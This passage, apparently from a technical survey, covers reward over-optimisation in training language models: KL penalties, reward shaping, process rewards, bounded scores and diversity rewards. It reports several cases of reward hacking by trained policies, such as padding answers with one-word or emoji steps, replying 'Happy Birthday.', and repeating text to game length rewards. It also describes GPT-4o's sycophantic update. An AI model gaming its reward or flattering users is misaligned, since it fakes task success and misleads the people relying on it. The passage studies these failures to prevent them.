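The law comes from a simple selection problem. A large pool contains all possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant, and the developer has M pairwise comparisons of answers from the pool. The reference model picks among relevant answers without regard to reward.

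Two arguments each put an upper limit on the gain. The first uses a standard inequality for KL divergence to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2K). The second is based on the number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so moving the policy further than the data can guide it adds no further gain. Aouad and colleagues constructed a policy that comes within a factor of about √2 of these limits when K and M are large.

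With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000 comparisons, pM is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9, so the maximum gain is about 3.7. Ten times as much data raises the maximum to only 4.3. If the developer keeps the budget at 2 nats, the maximum is 2 with either amount of data.

They recommend setting the budget K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible improvements, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In the idealised model, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

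To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they measured the peak gold reward across a range of best-of-n settings. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the law's √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) explained 97.2%.

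The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the evidence for its exact form is weaker. Without noise, log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and its fit did not differ significantly from that of √(log M). The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. When noise changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M), explaining 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%.

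These experiments tested only how the gain depends on M. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the KL target, without training a policy or collecting human labels. A developer who wants a number for K also has to estimate p, and PPO may need many more nats than the formula suggests. The theory also explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy equals the average true reward given the data, so excess KL divergence would be wasted but would not lower the true reward. In practice, the true reward falls because the proxies used are worse than this ideal.

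### Why a small divergence can still be unsafe

A budget of this kind works when large reward errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly. It shows that weakening the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true quality when errors are light-tailed, but that when they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and are no better than the reference model.

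For example, suppose that under the reference model, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Outputs that the reward model overrates by more than 10,000 points then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that produces one of these outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the gain at 0.02 nats would be at most 0.17 points.

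Larger errors are an even better bargain. Outputs overrated by more than 100 million points, produced 0.01% of the time, bring in 10,000 points for 0.0045 nats. No penalty strength β prevents this, because the normalising constant Z in the target distribution is infinite for every β. (A real language model has a finite number of outputs up to a given length, so Z is finite, but the best policy can still depend on absurdly overrated outputs.)

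Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They consider heavy tails a risk for future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. But light tails are limited reassurance, because the true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues without any sign of extreme errors. Real errors probably depend on true quality, or on how the policy reaches an output, in ways that measuring the tails doesn't detect.

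The reference model is a second weak point. Most reference models learned to imitate what people write, so a KL penalty roughly discourages the policy from doing anything those people wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that this penalty becomes unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person or policy.

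Keeping a policy close to a prediction of a person is a weaker constraint than keeping it close to the person. If the person would never take an action, a policy that sometimes takes it has an infinite KL divergence from that person. A predictor with limited evidence cannot rule actions out so completely, so it gives many strange actions a small positive probability, and a policy can sometimes take them while staying within a KL limit. For example, an average drift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer. That is enough for the policy always to produce one particular answer that the reference model would give about once in 500 million attempts.

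Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose, so far only in theory, replacing the principle with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Taken literally, this is much stricter, since it rules out any action that the trusted person might decline to take.

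### Chi-squared penalties and pessimistic rewards

A chi-squared penalty makes extreme changes in probability much more expensive. It replaces the KL divergence with

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. In the case with errors above 10,000 points, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. The average error can change by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the reference model, even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as that standard deviation is finite. In the invented case, the standard deviation is 0.87 points, so limiting the chi-squared divergence to 1 would limit the gain from errors to 0.87 points.

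The same property makes it harder to reach good outputs that are rare. Suppose the reference model produces an excellent answer once in a million attempts and the developer wants it half the time. The KL divergence would be a manageable 6.2 nats, but the chi-squared divergence would be 250,000. Both penalties depend only on probabilities, so neither distinguishes a rare excellent output from a rare mistake. A chi-squared penalty also does not even out the probabilities of equally good outputs. Its target distribution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so A would remain 60 times as likely as B.

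Pessimistic rewards account for error in the reward score. A developer might train several reward models on the same preferences and use the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a multiple of their disagreement. If three models give one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and give another 0, 1 and 5, both answers average 2. The lowest scores are 1.9 and 0, so under the first method the policy receives much less reward for the second answer.

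An ensemble of reward models helps only where the models' scores differ. Models trained on the same data can all learn the same mistake, such as scoring long answers too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Pessimistic scoring can also penalise unexpected outputs that users want, because the models' scores are likely to differ for an original poem as well as for a broken one.

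### Moving gradually

Developers also control the pace of training, in the hope of noticing or preventing a decline. One method adjusts β during the run. As Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes, the first work on reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models set a target for the KL divergence and corrected β after each step t:

e_t = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

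β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

If the target KL is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The rule limits this to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per step and would take 35 steps to double at that rate. The method brings runs with different random seeds to the same KL budget, which makes them easier to compare, but it does not find the right budget. If the target were beyond the point where true reward peaks, the method would move the policy past that peak and true reward would fall. According to Lambert, most developers now use a small fixed β or no KL penalty.

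Clipped updates, as in PPO, limit how far the policy moves in each step but not in total. Even if a token's probability could rise by at most 20% per step, 22 steps could multiply it by 55. Many batches with the same bias can therefore move the policy far from where it started. Gao and colleagues nevertheless thought that PPO's limit on each step slowed the growth of KL divergence and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

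A developer can also reset the reference model, periodically replacing it with the current policy so that the KL penalty starts again from zero. If each stage reached its target exactly, it would multiply the current reference probabilities by exp(R/β). After m stages, the target would be the same as using the original reference model with a penalty of β/m, so five stages at β = 0.5 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.1. Resets remove the limit on total movement, which helps if the reward is sound but leaves the model less protected against a flawed one.

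Early stopping needs no change to the objective. The developer saves the policy at intervals, measures the true reward on separate prompts, and keeps the best version. Measuring the true reward is difficult, since a proxy would not have been needed if it were easy. Choosing the best of many saved versions on a small test also favours versions that scored well by luck, so the chosen model needs to be tested again on data that was not used to choose it.

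### How the KL estimator changes training

Software estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and a seemingly minor choice of estimator can decide whether training works. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common ones, k1 and k3. With r as the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's,

k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The k1 and k3 estimators both give the correct KL divergence on average. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then k1 is 0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second, while k3 is 0.07 and 1.61. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.23 nats. k3 is often preferred because it varies less between samples, but the two can push the policy in opposite directions.

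Subtracting k1 from the reward has the intended effect of penalising the first token, which the policy uses too often, and rewarding the second, which it uses too rarely. Subtracting k3 instead penalises the second token heavily and the first hardly at all, which in this example moves the policy further from the reference model.

Putting the KL estimate in the loss changes its effect, because the software then differentiates the estimate itself. The gradient of k1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so k1 adds noise but no pull towards the reference model. k3 has the gradient of a forward KL divergence at each token, which does pull the policy back. GRPO usually uses k3 in the loss, so the reverse-KL target describes it only approximately.

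Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1, and found:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

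Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave better results. With β = 0.05, its accuracy for the Qwen model averaged 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy with both methods.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, which updates the policy on answers produced by an older version of it. These runs became unstable without a penalty, and either stable version of the penalty steadied them. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference model closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

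These results are a reason to be careful with experiments that report only β. Two runs with the same β can have different targets, or one can have no effective penalty.

### Stronger penalties with verifiable rewards

Automatic checks remove many of a reward model's errors, but correct answers to training problems are still only a proxy for the ability to solve new ones. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. The training reward kept rising while accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest rose and then fell. They returned to the best saved version, made it the reference model, and continued training with different penalties.

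With the penalty weight β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. With β = 1, it held steady but did not improve. Using the original model as the reference instead quickly made performance worse. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, helpful or harmful, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also prevented further learning.

Huang and colleagues found that stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence but reduced the forward KL divergence much less, a sign that the policy was losing solutions the reference model would have produced. Reverse KL can stay low even when a policy loses many of them. If a policy drops half of the reference model's outputs by probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it drops 90%, the divergence is 2.3 nats. The forward KL divergence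 is infinite in both cases.

Their alternative, ARMOR, adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of sampled answers, so the policy keeps learning from solutions it might otherwise lose. It also calculates updates for a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which allows larger changes where the reference model already gives a token high probability. Adding the correct answers alone prevented the collapse, and the mixture raised the best accuracy further. After 200 more training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The researchers used that contest to choose which version to report, so the rise from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 is better evidence. Resetting the reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than never resetting it, though they tested this only within ARMOR. The method takes extra computing time because the reference model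 must also generate answers.

Other comparisons favour weak penalties or none, but they often change several things at once. In *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model averaged 48.7% on mathematics benchmarks when trained using GRPO with β = 0.001, and 53.9% when trained using a version of DAPO, a related method without a KL penalty. DAPO also used looser clipping, so the penalty alone may not explain the gap. The baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Training with varied prompt templates and a reward for following each template's format postponed the collapse beyond 2,000 steps without a KL penalty.

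Lambert reports that recent training recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models have no penalty for distance from a reference model. In his own team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty's weight, β, to zero in the final recipe. Drift between the policy in training and the version that had produced the samples was a more urgent problem. Instability grew when an agent took more than 10 turns and did not appear below 5 turns. Some newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which those two versions differ too much.

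KL divergence is useful to measure even when training doesn't penalise it. Lambert notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much of its earlier skills a model forgot.

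## Shaping the reward: credit for steps, bounded scores and length terms

KL penalties and clipped updates limit how a policy changes, but they cannot provide a learning signal when the reward lacks one. On a task with many steps, every answer in a group may score zero, and the policy then learns nothing from GRPO, even if some answers went wrong only at the last step.

Reward shaping can fill this gap with extra rewards for partial progress, but the policy may learn to collect them and neglect the task. For example, a learner that earns a bonus for every second it balances a bicycle may ride in circles instead of heading for its destination. Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the policy something new to exploit. The risk depends largely on how the extra rewards add up over a whole output.

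### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that does not change which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and Φ might estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Each step then earns the following amount on top of its ordinary reward:

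F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 1, two four-step answers to the same question might look like this:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer: potential | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right answer: extra reward | | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
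| Wrong answer: potential | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer: extra reward | | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Both rows of extra rewards add up to −0.2. Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the starting potential, and that is the same for every answer to the question. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the totals become 0.8 and −0.2, so the gap is still 1. A hundred filler steps that leave the potential at 0.7 earn zero, so padding doesn't increase the reward either.

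The benefit comes when training credits each step with the reward that follows it. Without shaping, all four steps of the right answer get 1 and all four steps of the wrong answer get 0. With shaping, the steps of the right answer get 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and those of the wrong answer get −0.2, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.1. The heaviest blame falls on the third step, where the answer went wrong. (Basic GRPO, which scores each answer by its total, would see no difference, because the constant −0.2 disappears when it subtracts the group mean.)

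*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, unless the developer knows more about the task, any change to the reward that lacks this form, other than rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lacked the form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

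The cancellation requires every output to end at the same potential, normally zero. In the theorem, every episode ends in one special state, and the lecture notes *Inverse RL* show that the formula exempts this state when γ is 1. A developer could easily break the condition by using a reward model's score for the finished answer as the last potential. Suppose that score is 0.9 for a wrong but persuasive answer and 0.1 for a right but clumsy one. The extra rewards now total 0.7 and −0.1. If the developer doubles their weight, the wrong answer earns a total reward of 1.4 and the right one 0.8.

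The theorem is also about the best policy, which training may never reach. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as building the potential into the learner's initial estimates of future reward. This kind of shaping can therefore give the learner a better starting point, but a bad potential gives it a worse one. If training stops early, the policy may still reflect the potential's errors.

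The KL target does not change either, because shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt, and that constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Potential-based shaping can help a policy find a rare correct solution sooner, but it cannot give that solution a higher probability than the target does.

### Paying for every step that looks right

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the simplest way to use one is to add its scores to the reward for a correct answer. These scores do not cancel, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more steps.

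Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with PPO on competition mathematics. They gave the step scores a weight of 1 and a correct final answer a weight of 5, so a correct solution earns 9.75 if it has five steps that each score 0.95, while a wrong answer earns at least 12 if it is padded with 100 steps that each score only 0.12.

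Their small Qwen2 model learned to exploit this. Its answers grew longer and split into more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One answer, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opened with steps that only announced a plan ("Understand pattern") and scored up to 0.98. Later steps included "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13, and the whole answer received a reward of 146.42.

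The way the researchers labelled the process reward model's training data probably contributed. Another model completed each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. Pointless steps rarely stop a capable model from solving the problem, so this procedure would label most of them correct.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

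clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, steps that score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 get 0, 0 and −0.50. A filler step that scores 0.12 now costs 0.78. The second repair, called Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets nothing from the process reward model, and the one before it keeps its full score. For four steps with scores a, b, c and d, the rewards are

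a − b, b − c, c, 0

and they add up to a, however many steps there are. The terms cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, although the score of the first step survives. A policy could still gain by making its opening step look good, but only by 1 point at most, against 5 for a correct answer.

These are the results on the MATH test set, a collection of competition problems. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and sampling was at temperature 1:

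| Training reward | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer + raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The figures for raw step scores were taken after the first of five passes through the data, because performance then got much worse. The two repairs prevented this collapse, but together they raised greedy accuracy by less than one percentage point over a reward for correct answers alone. Across six Qwen models, the combination still beat that reward on nearly every measure, so the small improvement is probably real.

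Length penalties, the obvious remedy for padding, worked less well. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. Some padded versions still scored above the originals, whether the reward included a constant penalty for each step or was divided by length.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

A chain of reasoning is usually only as good as its weakest step, and people using process reward models to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule in training. Its method, PURE, gives each step up to and including the worst one the worst score as its return (the later reward that training credits to it), and gives the remaining steps zero.

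Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6. If each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the returns are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, so even the bad third step has a positive return. Under PURE, the returns are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. PURE's returns also stay within the range of a single score, whereas sums grow with the number of steps.

In practice the software replaces each score rᵢ with a weighted version and leaves the rest of the training code as it was:

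rᵢ* = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the third step in the example gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average score over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The process reward model had given higher scores to steps that set out a plan than to steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problems. When they used the minimum step reward instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the accuracy of ordinary training with verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

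Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around training step 270, policies trained on process rewards alone began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give an empty answer. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. A polite remark contains no error, so it scored well, and a one-line reply has no other steps that could lower the minimum.

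A few reliable checks were enough to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems and kept the process rewards for all of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for verifiable rewards alone. Almost all of that lead comes from one contest, AMC 2023, where the combination scored 82.5% and each of the others scored 60.0%. The averages on the other four benchmarks were 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combination also had the highest average on the other two models, but each figure is for the best saved version, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

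In a run with the process rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that happened to end with the right result, so they passed even the check against known answers. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such answers zero reward hardly helped, because the policy began repeating itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

### Bounding the score of a reward model

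Reward models that score whole answers have a related weakness. Their scores have no fixed ceiling, so one extreme score can outweigh many sensible ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through a sigmoid, the same logistic function that DPO uses, which flattens at both ends:

shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

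Here r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt. Because reward models of this type learn from comparisons, the shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer.

| Score above the reference answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
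| Shaped reward | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The first point above the reference adds 0.231 to the shaped reward, while the five points between 6 and 11 add only about 0.002 in total. Suppose one policy always gives answers 1 point better than the reference, and another matches the reference 90% of the time and otherwise exploits a flaw to score 11 points above it. The second policy has a higher average raw gain (1.1 points against 1.0) but a lower average shaped reward (0.55 against 0.73).

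Bounding the reward also limits the effect of rare but hugely overrated outputs. If the reward cannot exceed 1, an output that a policy produces once in 1,000 attempts adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, however much the reward model overrates it.

The sigmoid changes the KL target in the same way. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and they score 6 and 11 points above the reference answer, the second is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the first in the target with raw scores, but only about 1.6 times as likely with shaped rewards. However, an answer that scores 1 point above the reference is still e⁴⁶ times as likely as one that scores the same as the reference, so the sigmoid does little to preserve variety among ordinary answers.

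Bounded rewards also make PPO more stable. PPO trains its value function by minimising squared errors, so a few very large rewards can ruin its predictions and distort the advantages. Fu and colleagues measure the score relative to the reference answer so that early scores fall where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. This works because training starts from the reference model.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples. A language model then compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, and the one trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%. Rescaling the scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average gave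 0.0%, perhaps because the limits rose along with the average.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% mostly reflects how badly the raw-score run had collapsed by the time of testing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the best version saved during a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less, and they found that they could use the levelling-off of the reward as a signal to stop. In further tests, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw scores, but Qwen3-4B did not. The sigmoid also made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function to destabilise.

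The sigmoid is a drawback for anyone trying to get exceptional outputs, because it gives a brilliant answer and a badly overrated one almost the same reward as a merely good answer.

### Length rewards and repetition

In the same experiment, the average answer became about a third longer with the sigmoid and more than twice as long with raw scores. Reward models often favour long answers, but length can also grow uncontrollably when the reward depends only on the final result.

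In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models that had already learned to write long reasoning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Both models wrote longer answers until they hit the limit, which cut off many answers before they reached a conclusion. Accuracy then fell, at some points to near zero.

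Yeo and colleagues replaced this with a reward that depends on length as well as correctness. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Among correct answers shorter ones earn more, which discourages waste, and among wrong answers longer ones lose less, which encourages the policy to keep thinking when a problem is hard. An answer that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty. Between the extremes the reward follows half a cosine wave:

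R(L) = r_L + ½ (r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

L is the length of the answer, L_max is the limit, and r₀ and r_L are the rewards at zero length and at the limit, which are set separately for correct and wrong answers. For example, suppose the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5 with length, and the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks from −1 to −0.5. A correct answer then earns 0.93 at a quarter of the limit and 0.57 at three quarters, while a wrong answer gets −0.93 and −0.57.

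This made length and accuracy much steadier, but it also allowed a new form of reward hacking. When the policy has no chance of solving a problem, it can raise its reward only by writing more. In the illustration, lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises the reward by 0.36 points, whatever the extra text contains. With enough training, the policy lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

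The remedy was a penalty on repeated sequences of tokens, which worked best when it fell on the repeated tokens themselves instead of on the whole answer. Yeo and colleagues gave each kind of reward its own discount factor, so that the advantage at token t became

A_t = Σ_l Σ_m γ_m^l r_{m,t+l} − V(s_t)

where m runs over the kinds of reward, l counts tokens ahead and V is the value function. A low discount factor for repetition keeps the blame close to the offending words. Correctness needs a high one, because the step that made a solution possible may come thousands of tokens before the answer. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens ahead has almost no weight (about 0.00004), while at γ = 0.999 it keeps 37% of its value. When the researchers lowered the discount factor for correctness, the policy abandoned promising approaches too quickly and performed worse.

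Reinforcement learning with both the length reward and the repetition penalty raised a Qwen model's average score on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. The same model collapsed when trained with the plain reward for correct answers. However, output length exploded if the reward for a correct answer rose with length. The pressure to write more was also greater when accuracy was low, so the repetition penalty had to be stronger.

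Longer answers do not always indicate better reasoning, even without repetition. In another run, which started from a Qwen model without the long-reasoning examples, answers first became shorter and then longer, but never longer than the original model's. The KL divergence fell as the answers lengthened, and Yeo and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty was simply pulling the policy back towards the original model's behaviour.

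### Added reward terms in ChatGPT

Companies that train chatbots combine many reward signals, and two accounts from OpenAI describe the unexpected effects one signal had in a public product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

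The update had introduced an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 10% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If user ratings get more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall, even though neither signal has changed.

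The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so the case does not isolate the effect of the reward. It is stronger evidence of how testing can miss a problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same proxy it had used in training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

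The other account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a much less harmful problem. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. That style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was roughly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

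The reward was meant to encourage playful language. When comparing answers to the same task, it scored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. A reward for livelier writing had thus produced a stock phrase, and rewards for novelty carry the same risk.

The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy style, where the reward did not apply. Over training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The formula for the target distribution treats each prompt separately, but a single network answers all of them, so a change rewarded on one prompt can show up in the answers to others. Developers had also reused some of the model's outputs in later supervised training, which reinforced the habit.

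OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

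## Rewards for novelty and diversity

A reward that scores each answer on its own gives an answer the same score however often the policy produces it. A novelty reward also depends on other answers, so it can fall as an answer becomes common. It can therefore raise the probability of a rare good answer relative to a common one of equal quality, which a KL penalty cannot do at any strength. But it also gives the policy another way to get reward without doing the task.

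Anyone who designs a reward for novelty or diversity has to choose how to measure difference, which outputs to compare against, and how to combine novelty with quality.

### Measures of difference

The simplest measures compare wording. One is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer to the same prompt. It takes little compute, but it scores "the old man walked slowly home" and "an elderly gentleman ambled back to his house" as completely different, although they mean the same thing.

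Comparing embeddings comes closer to comparing meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Averaging these distances over a group can be misleading. Suppose four answers form two pairs of identical answers, with a distance of 1 between the pairs. The average distance is 0.67, compared with 1 for four unrelated answers, although the group contains only two ideas. DQO, the method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), uses a determinant instead. It puts the similarities between all the answers in a matrix and computes the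 determinant, which equals the squared volume that the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. It is zero for the two pairs of identical answers, because a duplicate adds no new dimension.

To compare the two measures, they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations. After ordinary GRPO, 97 of the recommendations were Tokyo and 3 were New York. With a reward for average distance, the recommendations included four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville accounted for 85 of the 100. With a reward for the determinant, the recommendations included eleven cities, and Budapest was the most common, with 45.

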